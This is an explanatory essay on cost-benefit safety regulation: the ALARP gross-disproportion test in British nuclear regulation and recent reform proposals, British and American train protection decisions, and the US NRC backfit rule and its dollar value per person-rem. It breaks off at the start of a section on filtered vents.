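ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it? The answer to the second is usually a qualitative argument, with numbers introduced late, if at all.

The operator starts with relevant good practice, which means the precautions that would normally be enough in similar circumstances. ONR does not expect the best practice anyone has achieved. Official codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' guidance, then industry and international standards, and finally unwritten industry customs. If a standard precaution fits the case, the operator can adopt it without calculating anything. It may take a different approach, since no statute mentions good practice, but ONR does not usually accept a lower level of protection. For a new or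 unusual hazard, good practice is only a starting point.

Next the operator lists its **options**, beginning with the safest. Removing a hazard is better than reducing it, and reducing it is better than controlling it. For instance, switching to a hydraulic fluid that doesn't burn is better than storing less of one that does. The list must include partial measures and combinations, so if a full measure is too expensive, the operator still has to consider doing part of it. ONR also wants operators to look for quick, simple steps they can take while they work on a fuller solution.

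The operator may count as costs the price of equipment, installation and training, and the profit it loses while the plant is shut. If it can do the work during a planned shutdown, it may count lost profit only for the extra days the work adds. If the plant would produce the same output later, HSE allows little more than the interest on the delayed income. The operator may not argue that it can't afford a measure. ONR holds every operator to the same standard whatever its size or resources, which is the opposite of a share cap.

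The **benefit** is the expected harm the measure prevents, including deaths, injuries, evacuation, food bans, land restrictions and clean-up costs. HSE doubles the value of preventing a death if the cause is cancer, which matters a good deal for radiation.

The benefits of a safety measure often arrive decades after the operator has paid for it, so analysts discount them, counting a future pound as worth less than a present one. HSE discounts costs at the Treasury's rate of 3.5 per cent a year. It discounts health and safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5 per cent, because it assumes that people will value their safety about 2 per cent more each year as they get richer. A benefit of £1m in 40 years' time is worth about £250,000 today at 3.5 per cent, and about £550,000 at 1.5 per cent.

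The operator then divides cost by benefit and compares the result with a **disproportion factor**. HSE has no algorithm for choosing the factor, and the courts have never said what it should take into account. The best-known figures come from the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. He suggested about 2 for the public where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors took these figures as their starting point, and its inspectors for other hazardous industries used similar ones. In HSE's chemical plant example, a factor of 10 raises the limit from about £9,300 to £93,000.

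People disagree on what these rules of thumb are. According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry in practice uses a factor of 10 when a risk is at ONR's upper number and a factor of 1 when it is at the lower number. An operator with a very low public risk might therefore think it can refuse a measure that costs 1.5 times its benefit, while an inspector who follows Locke would say it can't.

The last step is **sensitivity analysis**, in which the operator changes its assumptions to see whether the answer changes. Even if the answer holds, HSE does not let the operator use cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice, or as the only argument for refusing any other measure. ONR doesn't need or expect a cost-benefit analysis for most decisions.

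### A backup pump

Suppose a reactor has 40 years left to run. In one possible accident, its cooling fails and 10,000 people nearby each receive a dose of 100 mSv. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that dose gives each of them an extra 0.5 per cent chance of dying of cancer, or 50 expected deaths in total. Evacuation, clean-up and lost land would cost £2bn. A £3m backup pump would cut the annual chance of the accident from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000.

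These figures are invented, but the value of a death is HSE's current £2,264,000, doubled for cancer to £4,528,000.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents prevented | 1/100,000 × 40 years | 0.0004 |
| Expected deaths prevented | 50 × 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Value of those deaths | 0.02 × £4,528,000 | £90,560 |
| Value of other harm prevented | £2bn × 0.0004 | £800,000 |
| Total benefit | £90,560 + £800,000 | £890,560 |
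| Cost divided by benefit | £3m ÷ £890,560 | 3.4 |

The operator may refuse the pump if the factor is 2 but must buy it if the factor is 10. The operator would argue that the factor should be low because any one resident's chance of dying from this accident is only 1 in 10 million a year, well inside the broadly acceptable band. An inspector could reply that 50 people would die and a district would have to be evacuated, and that HSE wants operators to consider the severity of an accident as well as the risk to each person. The guidance does not settle which of them is right.

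The sensitivity analysis doesn't settle whether the operator must install the pump either. If the pump prevents three times as many accidents as the engineers think, the ratio falls to 1.1, and the operator would have to install it even under a factor of 2. If it prevents a third as many, the ratio rises to 10.1, which exceeds even a factor of 10, so the operator would not have to install it. Discounting the benefits at 1.5 per cent raises the ratio from 3.4 to 4.5. Given how uncertain HSE warns the inputs can be, an operator that relied on a factor of 2 would not have a compelling case for refusing the pump.

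Nine-tenths of the benefit comes from avoiding evacuation, clean-up and lost land. If the analyst counted only the deaths, the ratio would be 33 and no factor Locke suggested would require the pump. What the analyst counts therefore matters more here than whether the factor is 2 or 10, although people argue far more about the factor.

The ratio also depends on the reactor's remaining life. With eight years left, the benefit would be a fifth as large and the ratio would be about 17. ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to upgrade, but only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed and typically no more than ten years away. Otherwise an operator could avoid an upgrade by promising to close soon, and then stay open.

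If similar reactors already had a backup pump as standard, the operator could not use any of this arithmetic to refuse one.

### Whether the factor should be above 1

*The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016), a study ONR commissioned from the consultancy NERA, justifies regulation partly by the gap between a firm's own losses and society's. But that gap only supports making the firm count the whole harm, which a disproportion factor of 1 does, so a higher factor needs another justification.

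One reason for a multiplier is uncertainty. Engineers have to estimate the frequency of accidents that have never happened, and they cannot include a failure that nobody has thought of. If their estimates tend to be too low, a multiplier helps to correct them. But HSE also asks for cautious inputs, and the two can compound. An analyst who triples the best estimate of frequency and then applies a factor of 10 has set the limit at 30 times the best estimate of the benefit, perhaps without noticing. It would be clearer to put all the caution into the estimate, where others can check it. But operators have an interest in low estimates and inspectors won't always catch them, so a crude multiplier may still be worth having.

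Defenders also say that the public minds one accident that kills 50 people more than 50 accidents that kill one each. If so, the factor should rise with the size of the accident. Locke's factors don't quite do this, because those for the public rise with the level of risk, and the one for workers would be the same for a fall from a ladder as for an explosion. HSE's instruction to consider severity partly addresses this, but HSE doesn't say how much severity should raise the factor.

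Some economists object to any factor above 1 because they think it misdirects money. With a factor of 10, an operator may have to spend up to £22.6m to prevent one accidental death. The same money would prevent ten deaths if it were spent on measures that only just pass with a factor of 1. This objection is much stronger when the state pays, as it does for cleaning up old nuclear sites, than when a private operator does. The money a private operator saves by refusing a measure goes to its owners or customers rather than to a road-safety budget.

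Safety costs can also cause harm if they stop reactors from being built. Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset, could avoid 4.8m tonnes of carbon a year by replacing gas, and burning gas also damages people's health. An operator's ALARP calculation leaves out this harm because it covers only the risks that the operator controls. Fingleton accepts that regulators cannot consider the harm in individual decisions and wants the government to consider it when setting the general standard.

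Safety scholars worry that the calculation becomes a way to argue against safety measures. The operator pays the analyst, chooses which accidents to study and estimates both the cost and the benefit. It rarely needs a calculation to justify a measure it already wants, so the calculations that reach an inspector will tend to be arguments for doing less. In the pump example, leaving out the evacuation and the land made a borderline measure easy to reject. HSE appears to share this suspicion. It asks for sensitivity analysis particularly when an operator uses the numbers to "show" (HSE's inverted commas) that further measures are not reasonably practicable.

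If the scholars are right about nuclear power, we would expect many operators to use cost calculations to avoid spending money on safety. Recent British evidence mostly shows the opposite, though it comes from people whose job was to find excess.

### The case for reform

The arguments about excess are not new. Radov and colleagues called ONR an impressive regulator and thought it was fully meeting its main responsibility, but they suggested that it learn more about the costs its decisions impose, take economic advice on some issues, and refine its guidance on gross disproportion.

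At Sellafield, the large nuclear waste site in Cumbria, a public authority sets one budget for the whole operation. Radov and colleagues also wrote that this fixed budget, together with better relations between the regulator and the operator, appeared to encourage efficient regulation. That is plausible, because when the total is fixed, an inspector who insists on a minor improvement in one building can see that it delays work on a more dangerous one.

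In 2025 the prime minister appointed the economist John Fingleton to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. In his final report that November, he argued that operators and regulators had come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". Operators rarely quantified costs and often found it easier to add another precaution than to argue with an inspector. Inspectors seldom told them to stop.

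His examples include the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Its spent fuel pool was in the normal position for that type of reactor, but some inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a different type, had a rule against lifting loads more than 30cm. One alternative used a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken up a lot of time and money.

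The same reactor also got expensive air filters, which reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. For a member of the public, that would be 0.0001 mSv a year, which carries a 1 in 200 million risk of fatal cancer. If the filters spared 1,000 people that dose every year for 60 years, they would prevent 0.0003 expected deaths, a benefit worth about £1,400 at HSE's value for cancer. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the designers would not have had to spend more than £14,000.

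The filters were therefore wasteful, but they are a poor argument against gross disproportion, because the existing test would not have required the designers to fit them. Either nobody applied the test or nobody was willing to defend the answer. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did challenge the earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94m and nine months.

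Fingleton's report does not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Outsiders therefore cannot check how typical the cases are. Operators also had more reason to tell the Taskforce about unnecessary filters than about useful ones that an inspector had made them fit.

#### What the Taskforce proposed

Fingleton recommended that operators use cost-benefit analysis more and that the government drop the word "grossly". The test would then be whether a measure is proportionate, given the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and any official guidance. Fingleton also thought the existing law was inconsistent. In a 2011 Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding.

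The last item on his list is whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity from taking place". This could change the test more than dropping "grossly" would. At present an operator cannot refuse a measure on the grounds that it can't afford it. If a measure's effect on the whole project counts, a developer could argue that an expensive precaution would make its power station unviable. The same precaution might then be proportionate at a profitable station but not at a marginal one. The protection of people living nearby would depend on the project's finances, which is also the main weakness of a share cap.

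He also wanted the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, and to direct regulators to treat any risk in the broadly acceptable band as already ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. This would be a risk threshold rather than a cost ceiling, because an operator below it could normally stop adding measures, however cheap the next one was. It would save a great deal of analysis, but would also give operators less reason to look for the £100 fix.

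Much then depends on where the broadly acceptable band begins. Fingleton thinks 0.02 mSv is far too low, since the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. This comparison doesn't establish where the threshold should be, because people cannot easily avoid natural radiation, while an operator may be able to avoid a discharge cheaply. But it does show an oddity in the framework, which would put the average person's dose in the unacceptable band if it came from a power station. Assuming a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, 2.7 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400.

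#### The government and the regulator

Ministers accepted all the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but changed this one. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), they promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas Fingleton had wanted to replace it. They also promised to maintain the current level of protection for workers and the public. If they do, most of the savings will have to come from measures the law never required, such as the air filters. A definition might still help with those, because an operator with a clear rule is more likely to refuse them.

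The government also said it would let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. At the time of its 2025 guide, ONR believed it could not lawfully weigh factors such as decarbonisation or maintaining the electricity supply.

39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) suggests that a new proportionality test could have implications for every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act, not just nuclear power. A government that wants cheaper reactors might therefore also relax the rules for chemical plants, without anyone having shown that those rules are too strict. The paper notes that the government had announced a bill that May but had given very little detail of what would be in it.

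ONR has moved faster to change its own numerical criteria. In July 2026 it proposed replacing its Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels", partly because operators had been treating the objectives as targets (ONR, 2026). Under the proposal, inspectors should not seek further improvements once a site meets the new level. The level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year for people off site in normal operation, and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv a year for employees who do not work with radiation.

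On the usual assumption about cancer, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 5 in a million a year, five times the figure from which ONR derived the old level. ONR based the increase on likely doses around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured, and did not claim that radiation was less harmful than previously thought. These are sensible grounds for deciding where inspectors should spend their time, but weaker grounds for calling the remaining risk ALARP, which also depends on the cost of reducing it. ONR treats the two questions separately, since the operator's legal duty continues below the new level, but an operator that knows inspectors will not ask about lower doses may well stop reducing them.

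The overhaul of nuclear regulation is behind schedule. The government had promised that an expert panel would report on tolerable risk by June 2026, but ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings when it published its own proposals in late July. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations and that some of the work on defining risk was more than 90 days late. ONR's final principles are due in December 2026, and the government aims to finish the whole overhaul by the end of 2027, according to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026).

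## Automatic train protection in Britain and the United States

British railways have the same legal duty as nuclear operators. In 1995 the government relied on this duty to reject a national system that would stop trains from running through red signals, because the system would cost far more than the harm it would prevent. Two collisions over the next five years killed 38 people. In the United States, Congress required a similar system in 2008, and the regulator then estimated that it would cost about twenty times its safety benefit.

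### How the equipment stops a train

Most British trains already had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a warning in the cab as the train approaches a red signal. If the driver doesn't cancel the warning, the system applies the brakes. But a driver can cancel it, perhaps out of habit, and carry on through the signal.

Automatic train protection (ATP) closes this gap. Equipment beside the track transmits to the train how far it may go and how fast. An onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time, and this speed falls as the train gets closer to the signal. If the driver goes faster than that, the computer applies the brakes. It enforces speed limits on curves in the same way.

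The computer has to act early because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. A train braking at 12 per cent of gravitational acceleration, a rate British engineers assumed for one of their systems, needs about 465 metres to stop from 74 mph and about 1,300 metres from 125 mph. Equipment that brakes only when the train reaches a red signal therefore acts too late for a fast train, unless the track beyond is clear for a long way.

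### The British decision

In December 1988 a collision near Clapham Junction in south London killed 35 people (Hansard, 1989). The government asked a barrister, Anthony Hidden, to investigate. His report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), made 91 safety recommendations. According to The Independent, number 46 was automatic train protection (ATP). British Rail, the state railway, was to fit ATP to a large part of the network within five years, starting with the busiest lines. Ministers also accepted Hidden's proposal that inspectors check progress every six months (Hansard, 1990).

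ATP would not have prevented the Clapham collision. According to the trade magazine StrategicRISK, the signal had been installed wrongly and showed green when it shouldn't have, so the driver did nothing wrong. The case for ATP came from other accidents, including two that together killed seven people while the inquiry was under way.

British Rail tried two versions of ATP, on the Great Western and Chiltern lines out of London, and reported on the costs and benefits in 1994. Later accounts usually quote its estimate as about £14m for each death prevented. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) gives £3.22m as the value that British Rail and HSE came to use for preventing a passenger's death, so the cost was more than four times the benefit, counting only the deaths prevented. On these figures, a railway could refuse ATP if it used a disproportion factor of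 3, but not if it used 10.

In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted advice that fitting the pilot systems across the whole network was unjustifiable. His statement in Hansard (1995) gave two main reasons. Accidents that ATP could prevent caused only about 3 per cent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, thought that other safety investments would probably save more lives for the money.

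He did not rule ATP out everywhere. The pilots would continue, new high-speed lines would have ATP or something like it, and Railtrack, which had taken over the track and signals, would look for other places where it was worth the cost. This was sensible, because the equipment can be worth its cost at a busy junction even when it is not worth it on average across the country.

A lack of money had already slowed the work before anyone settled whether automatic train protection was worth its cost. Riddington and colleagues report that British Rail postponed installation after the government decided in 1993 to privatise the railways, and that it told the chief inspector its "tight financial situation" had affected the timetable. In law, an operator cannot refuse a safety measure because it is short of money, but a shortage can evidently delay the measure until there is a better reason to refuse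 it.

### What the estimate left out

The 1994 analysis excluded the largest possible accidents, in effect counting their cost as zero. The worst accident that ATP could have prevented, at Paisley in 1979, had killed seven people. British Rail recognised that a future accident could kill ten times as many and called this a crucial issue, but it found no ready way to quantify it.

Riddington and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a list of 480 accidents of the relevant kind, sorted into classes by severity. They measured severity in fatality equivalents, counting ten major injuries or 200 minor ones as one death. Of the 480 accidents, 400 caused almost no harm. If each of the others has the middle value for its class, the list totals about 252 fatality equivalents. The three worst accidents account for 72.5 of these, or 29 per cent.

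Leaving out those three would therefore understate ATP's value by a factor of about 1.4. If that were the only flaw in the £14m estimate, the correct figure would be about £10m per death prevented, still three times the value placed on preventing a death. The omission was a serious mistake, but correcting it probably wouldn't have justified ATP on every line.

The correction is uncertain because it depends on three accidents. One more crash with 70 deaths would raise the total deaths on the list by 28 per cent. The true frequency of such a crash might be one in 500 accidents or one in 5,000, and the data cannot show which.

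#### One route west of London

ATP could have passed the test on a single busy route even though it failed across the network. Riddington and colleagues examined the line between Paddington and Didcot, where both later collisions happened. A 1998 study for Thames Trains, which ran services there, had concluded that ATP was not worth the cost.

They used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each run randomly drew the number of accidents in each year and the severity of each accident, then compared the harm ATP would have prevented with its cost. They did 1,000 runs for each of ten sets of assumptions. Four of these sets show how much the results varied with the assumptions.

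| Yearly discount rate | Value of preventing a death | Runs in which ATP was worth it | Average net benefit | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | £1.0m | 10 per cent | −£6.4m | −£8.7m |
| 6 per cent | £2.5m | 36 per cent | £3.2m | −£4.0m |
| 3 per cent | £2.5m | 48 per cent | £10.8m | −£0.6m |
| 3 per cent | £3.3m | 61 per cent | £25.2m | £7.0m |

The first row is also based on fewer trains passing red signals, slower traffic growth and a shorter equipment life. The other three rows differ from each other only in the two columns shown.

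Riddington and colleagues thought the third row the most likely, and called the decision marginal because ATP was worth it in just under half the runs (their abstract says over half). But counting runs is a poor way to judge protection against rare disasters. A smoke alarm would fail the same test, because most houses never burn down. In most runs no catastrophe happens and ATP loses money, while in a few it prevents an enormous loss. The average across all runs in the third row is £10.8m in ATP's favour. An ordinary ratio test with a factor of 1 would therefore have required ATP on this route, if the analyst had included the large accidents.

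The discount rate matters almost as much. British Rail expected its major investments to earn 8 per cent a year, while the team preferred 3 per cent. Other things equal, cutting the rate from 6 per cent to 3 more than triples the average benefit. A railway that discounts future deaths at the rate of return it requires from its other investments will therefore reject a lot of safety equipment.

The work involves some hindsight, because it grew out of evidence for the inquiry into the two collisions and the team studied the line where they had occurred. Other busy lines that had no such collisions might have looked just as dangerous in 1995.

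### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

In September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. In October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles closer to Paddington, and hit an oncoming high-speed train, killing 31.

The government set up a separate inquiry into each, and a joint one on train protection under Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen. *The future for UK train protection systems*, Dyer's summary of the joint report, lets readers compare what each system would have done.

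| Collision | ATP | The cheaper system chosen after 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Clapham, 1988 | Would not have prevented it | Would not have prevented it |
| Southall, 1997 | Would have prevented it | Would not have prevented it |
| Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |

(The Clapham row follows from the cause of that accident, since neither system can correct a signal that wrongly shows green.)

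The train that crashed at Southall already had ATP as part of the Great Western pilot, but the equipment was not in use. Until the crash, the pilot had come close to being abandoned for lack of will. AWS was also switched off, because of a reported fault that nobody had fixed. Southall looks like the clearest case against the refusal, since only ATP would have stopped the train, but a decision in 1995 to equip the rest of the country would not have turned on the equipment this train already carried. A railway committed to ATP everywhere might still have tried harder to make it work.

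A single accident like Ladbroke Grove is weak evidence about an estimate of probability, so it can't settle whether the railway was unlucky or the team's figures were too low. Drivers passing red signals caused a fatal accident less than once every two years on average, so two in just over two years is not very surprising. The number of deaths at Ladbroke Grove is more surprising, because the team's central figures implied about ten accidents of all severities on the Paddington route in 25 years, before any growth in traffic, and a 6 per cent chance that at least one would reach ten fatality equivalents.

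According to Dyer, the joint inquiry accepted that any future ATP system would cost many times more than a cost-benefit analysis could support. It did not find that the earlier calculations had been wrong, and it made no judgement on whether the systems it was considering would pass such an analysis. It argued that cost-benefit analysis should not be the only criterion, because the public finds some accidents so abhorrent that decision-makers must also respond to that abhorrence.

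It also recommended against extending British Rail's version of ATP, which was by then old and had reliability problems. New European rules would require an incompatible system, the European Train Control System (ETCS), on many lines. If British Rail had done what Hidden asked, it would have had protection on a large part of the network from about 1994, but would later have faced a large bill to replace it. The inquiry wanted the law to require full protection by 2008 on routes faster than 100 mph (Railway Gazette, *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*), and by 2010 for all trains running above that speed.

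### The cheaper substitute

The replacement for national ATP was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which uses pairs of wire loops between the rails. The first pair is some distance before a signal. If the signal is red and a train crosses from one loop to the other too quickly, the brakes come on. A second pair at the signal stops any train that passes it at red, whatever its speed.

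This is much simpler than calculating a safe speed throughout the journey, but it works only at signals where the railway has installed the loops. Basic TPWS can stop a train travelling at up to 74 mph within the usual 200 yards of clear track beyond a signal, if the train's brakes are good enough. About a third of British track allowed speeds above 75 mph, and many trains had weaker brakes than the designers assumed. TPWS can also fail without the driver knowing, and then it won't apply the brakes when it should.

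Riddington and colleagues report Railtrack's estimate that TPWS would prevent about 65 per cent of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20 per cent of the cost of ATP. On those proportions, if ATP cost £14m per death prevented, TPWS would cost about £4.3m per death prevented. Upgrading from TPWS to full ATP would prevent the other 35 per cent of accidents for the other 80 per cent of the cost, or about £32m per death prevented.

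The case for ATP weakened once TPWS became a real option. Compared with doing nothing, ATP would cost £14m per death prevented, but TPWS offered most of the same benefit for a fifth of the money. The case weakens further once the railway has installed TPWS, because it can't recover what it spent. Full ATP would then cost its entire original price for the remaining 35 per cent of the benefit, or £40m per death prevented.

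In 2002 an industry team estimated that the inquiry's faster timetable for an improved system would cost £75m per life saved. The figure was this high largely because the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) was already being installed. The team also argued that the disruption would send passengers onto the roads, where more of them would die. The government accepted that the timetable should not be followed. A review in HSE's *Train Protection* agreed about the timetable but found many weaknesses in the team's economic analysis, including important effects that the team had seriously overstated or understated.

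Passenger groups had worried about this when they gave evidence to the joint inquiry. Even if TPWS, the cheaper system, was good value, they feared that companies which had just paid for it would put off the better one, ETCS, for as long as they could, perhaps for 30 years.

#### How long it took

The estimates for TPWS assumed a simple device that the railway could introduce quickly. The project began in 1995 but lost much of its momentum during privatisation. By the time trials started in 1998, it was considerably more complicated and expensive than planned, and in 2001 the estimated cost was over £450m. TPWS had probably lost some of its price advantage over ATP by then, since national ATP would have had to cost £2.25bn for TPWS to still be a fifth of the price.

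Under the industry's rules, Railtrack could not impose a new safety requirement on train companies unless it was reasonably practicable. Ministers got round this limit with the Railway Safety Regulations 1999, which they signed a few months before the Ladbroke Grove crash. Hansard (2002) describes the regulations as requiring ATP where reasonably practicable, and TPWS otherwise, on all trains and throughout the network by the end of 2003.

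TPWS would have prevented that collision, so the 31 deaths are better evidence against the four-year wait for this cheaper system than against the refusal of the expensive one. A railway that rejects a measure because a cheaper one is coming should be able to say when it will arrive, and should protect the most dangerous places in the meantime.

#### The record since

Drivers passed 771 signals at danger in 1994/95 and 596 in 1999/2000, a fall of 23 per cent before the main installation of TPWS. In the 2010s the figure was usually around 300 a year. TPWS was not the only cause of the decline, because the railway also improved driver training and signal layouts. The count also doesn't measure the main effect of TPWS, which is to stop a train after it has passed the signal and before it hits anything.

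A better measure would be the expected harm from these incidents. The joint inquiry thought TPWS would cut the chance of deaths by about two-thirds, and the industry later claimed it would avert over 80 per cent of the risk that ATP could. Both figures are forecasts, and fatal collisions are too rare to show which was closer. TPWS also can't do much when the wheels lose their grip on the rails, as at Salisbury.

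The rail regulator, ORR, says that all 28 of the inquiries' recommendations on train protection have been "closed or addressed". These include some that the government decided not to follow, such as the timetable for high-speed lines.

### Where the money went

Refusing ATP could have saved lives if the railway had used the money to prevent more deaths elsewhere. Mawhinney relied on this argument in his statement and listed several alternatives, including a device to remind drivers who had stopped at a red signal not to start again. The device alone might have delivered up to a quarter of the benefits of national ATP.

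But the statement set no budget for them, and some were still at the research stage. British Rail was also being broken up into companies with their own shareholders, and no rule required these companies to spend the savings on safety.

Evidence from the Great Western line suggests that much cheaper safety work was not being done. Before the Southall crash, the line had almost ten AWS faults a week, and trains often ran with the system switched off. The joint inquiry doubted that maintenance was any better elsewhere. Repairing a warning system the railway already owned must have been one of the best safety purchases available, and would have been a far more convincing use of the savings than a list of projects.

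This weakens the claim that refusing national ATP saved lives, though it doesn't show that national ATP was good value. The claim depends on the money being spent on saving lives elsewhere, and nobody appears to have arranged that. The 1995 decision is easier to defend as a judgement that the money was worth more to passengers and taxpayers in another form, such as lower fares, but ministers did not make that argument.

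### Positive train control in the United States

Positive train control (PTC) is the American version of ATP. It stops trains from colliding with each other, going too fast, entering track where people are working, or running through a switch set the wrong way. On most freight lines, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position by satellite navigation and compares it with instructions received by radio.

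The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had asked for such a system for decades. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates safety, had found that the safety benefits alone would not justify its cost. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles while its driver was sending text messages, and collided with a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress passed a law requiring the system, and the president signed it on 16 October.

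The law required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains, and on the large freight companies' busier lines that carried chemicals poisonous to inhale. It set no cost ceiling. When FRA issued its rule in 2010, it still had to publish an analysis of the costs and benefits over 20 years.

| Yearly discount rate | Cost | Safety benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
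| 3 per cent | $13.2bn | $674m | 20 |
| 7 per cent | $9.5bn | $440m | 22 |

The American ratio of cost to benefit is much worse than British Rail's. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, American railways would not have had to fit PTC. Counting rare disasters does not obviously justify the cost either, because the benefit would have to be twenty times larger, and the British list of accidents suggests multiplying it by only about 1.4. However, a collision that released a cloud of chlorine in a city could be far worse than any accident on that list, and this was one of the dangers Congress had in mind.

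The railways missed the deadline. Congress moved it to 2018, with extensions to 2020 for companies that had made enough progress. On 29 December 2020, FRA announced that PTC was working on all 57,536 miles of track where it was required. By industry estimates, freight and passenger railways spent roughly $15bn in total, close to FRA's prediction.

In the meantime, an Amtrak train took a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph in May 2015 and derailed, killing eight people. PTC would have prevented this, but so would a much cheaper measure. Amtrak already had older equipment on that line that could enforce a speed limit, but had set it up for the curve in only one direction. After the derailment, FRA ordered Amtrak to protect the other direction, which took days. As at Ladbroke Grove, a smaller programme would have prevented the deaths before the large one was finished.

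It is too early to measure how many lives PTC has saved. The Safety Board lists about 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented. They killed about 300 people, or roughly six a year. Those deaths came in clusters, so a few years with few or no such deaths since 2020 could be luck. PTC also cannot prevent collisions at road crossings or with people walking on the track, which together account for the great majority of American railway deaths.

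If PTC prevents six deaths a year for 25 years, its $15bn cost works out at roughly $100m per death prevented, about seven times the official value of a statistical life. Including the injuries, damage and chemical spills it prevents would lower this figure, while including maintenance would raise it. Better use of the track might eventually offset part of the cost, as British planners hoped it would with ETCS.

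Neither the American mandate nor the British refusal shows what else the money would have bought. Without the mandate, the railways might have spent the $15bn on improving road crossings, where far more people die, or paid it to shareholders. A law requiring them to spend a third as much on crossings would probably have prevented more deaths, but Congress was responding to the Chatsworth collision, and nobody had proposed that alternative.

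## Filtered vents and the price of radiation dose in the United States

Congress could order positive train control regardless of cost, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, normally has less freedom. Its own rules require it to show that a new requirement is worth the money before imposing it on a plant it has already approved. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, NRC staff wanted filters on the emergency vents of similar American reactors, even though the benefits they could express in dollars did not cover the cost. The commissioners declined to order the filters.

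### The backfit rule

A backfit is a new requirement on an existing plant, such as an order to add equipment. Section 50.109 of the federal regulations requires the NRC to carry out a "systematic and documented analysis" before imposing one. The NRC must find that the backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety, or of national security. According to the NRC's guidance, the agency must also find that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

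These are separate tests, and a cheap measure can fail the first one. Suppose a $5,000 alarm would prevent $20,000 of expected harm. A British operator would have to fit it, because it costs less than its benefit. The NRC probably could not require it, because preventing $20,000 of expected harm is hardly a substantial increase in protection. The NRC also bears the burden of proof, which in Britain falls on the operator, and it has no disproportion factor to support its case.

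The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* set out two exceptions. The NRC ignores cost if a plant needs the change to comply with existing requirements, or if the public would not have adequate protection without it. It must still document why the exception applies. The cost ceiling therefore covers only improvements to plants that the NRC already judges safe enough.

If the NRC decided that a reactor without a filter did not adequately protect the public, the operator would have to fit one whether it cost $15m or $150m. If the NRC instead classified the filter as an improvement, it would have to show that the filter was worth the price. The backfit rule sets no numerical threshold for "adequate", so the NRC makes this classification, the most important step in the decision, before doing any calculations.

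### Dollars per person-rem

The NRC needs a price for radiation dose to weigh an improvement against its cost. A rem is an American unit of dose equal to 10 mSv. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. Adding up doses this way assumes that risk is proportional to dose, as the British dose figures also do. This assumption is known as the linear no-threshold model.

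Until 1995 the NRC's price was $1,000 per person-rem. It covered all harm outside the plant, including property damage, and analysts did not discount it. In 1995 the NRC replaced it with $2,000 per person-rem, which analysts did discount and which covered only health effects, so they had to value property damage separately (NRC, 1995).

Discounting reduced the effect of the doubling. At 7 per cent a year, one of the two discount rates the NRC uses in its analyses today, $2,000 of benefit is worth about $1,020 if it comes in ten years and about $260 if it comes in 30. The new policy could therefore value a dose from an accident late in a plant's life at less than the old one did.

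A notice in the Federal Register (2022) announced the next figure, $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. Both figures come from multiplying the value of a statistical life by a risk per person-rem.

| Year issued | Value of a statistical life | Risk per person-rem | Product | Figure adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $3m | 0.00073 | $2,190 | $2,000 |
| 2022 | $9.0m | 0.00058 | $5,220 | $5,200 |

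The value of a statistical life tripled while the risk estimate fell by a fifth. Rounding to the nearest thousand dollars in 1995 had also cut the price of radiation dose by about 9 per cent. The NRC now has a method for keeping the price up to date, as well as low and high values for sensitivity tests. The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2m, and using that value would raise the price to about $8,200.

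The commissioners voted on filters in 2013, when the official price was still $2,000.

### What a filtered vent does

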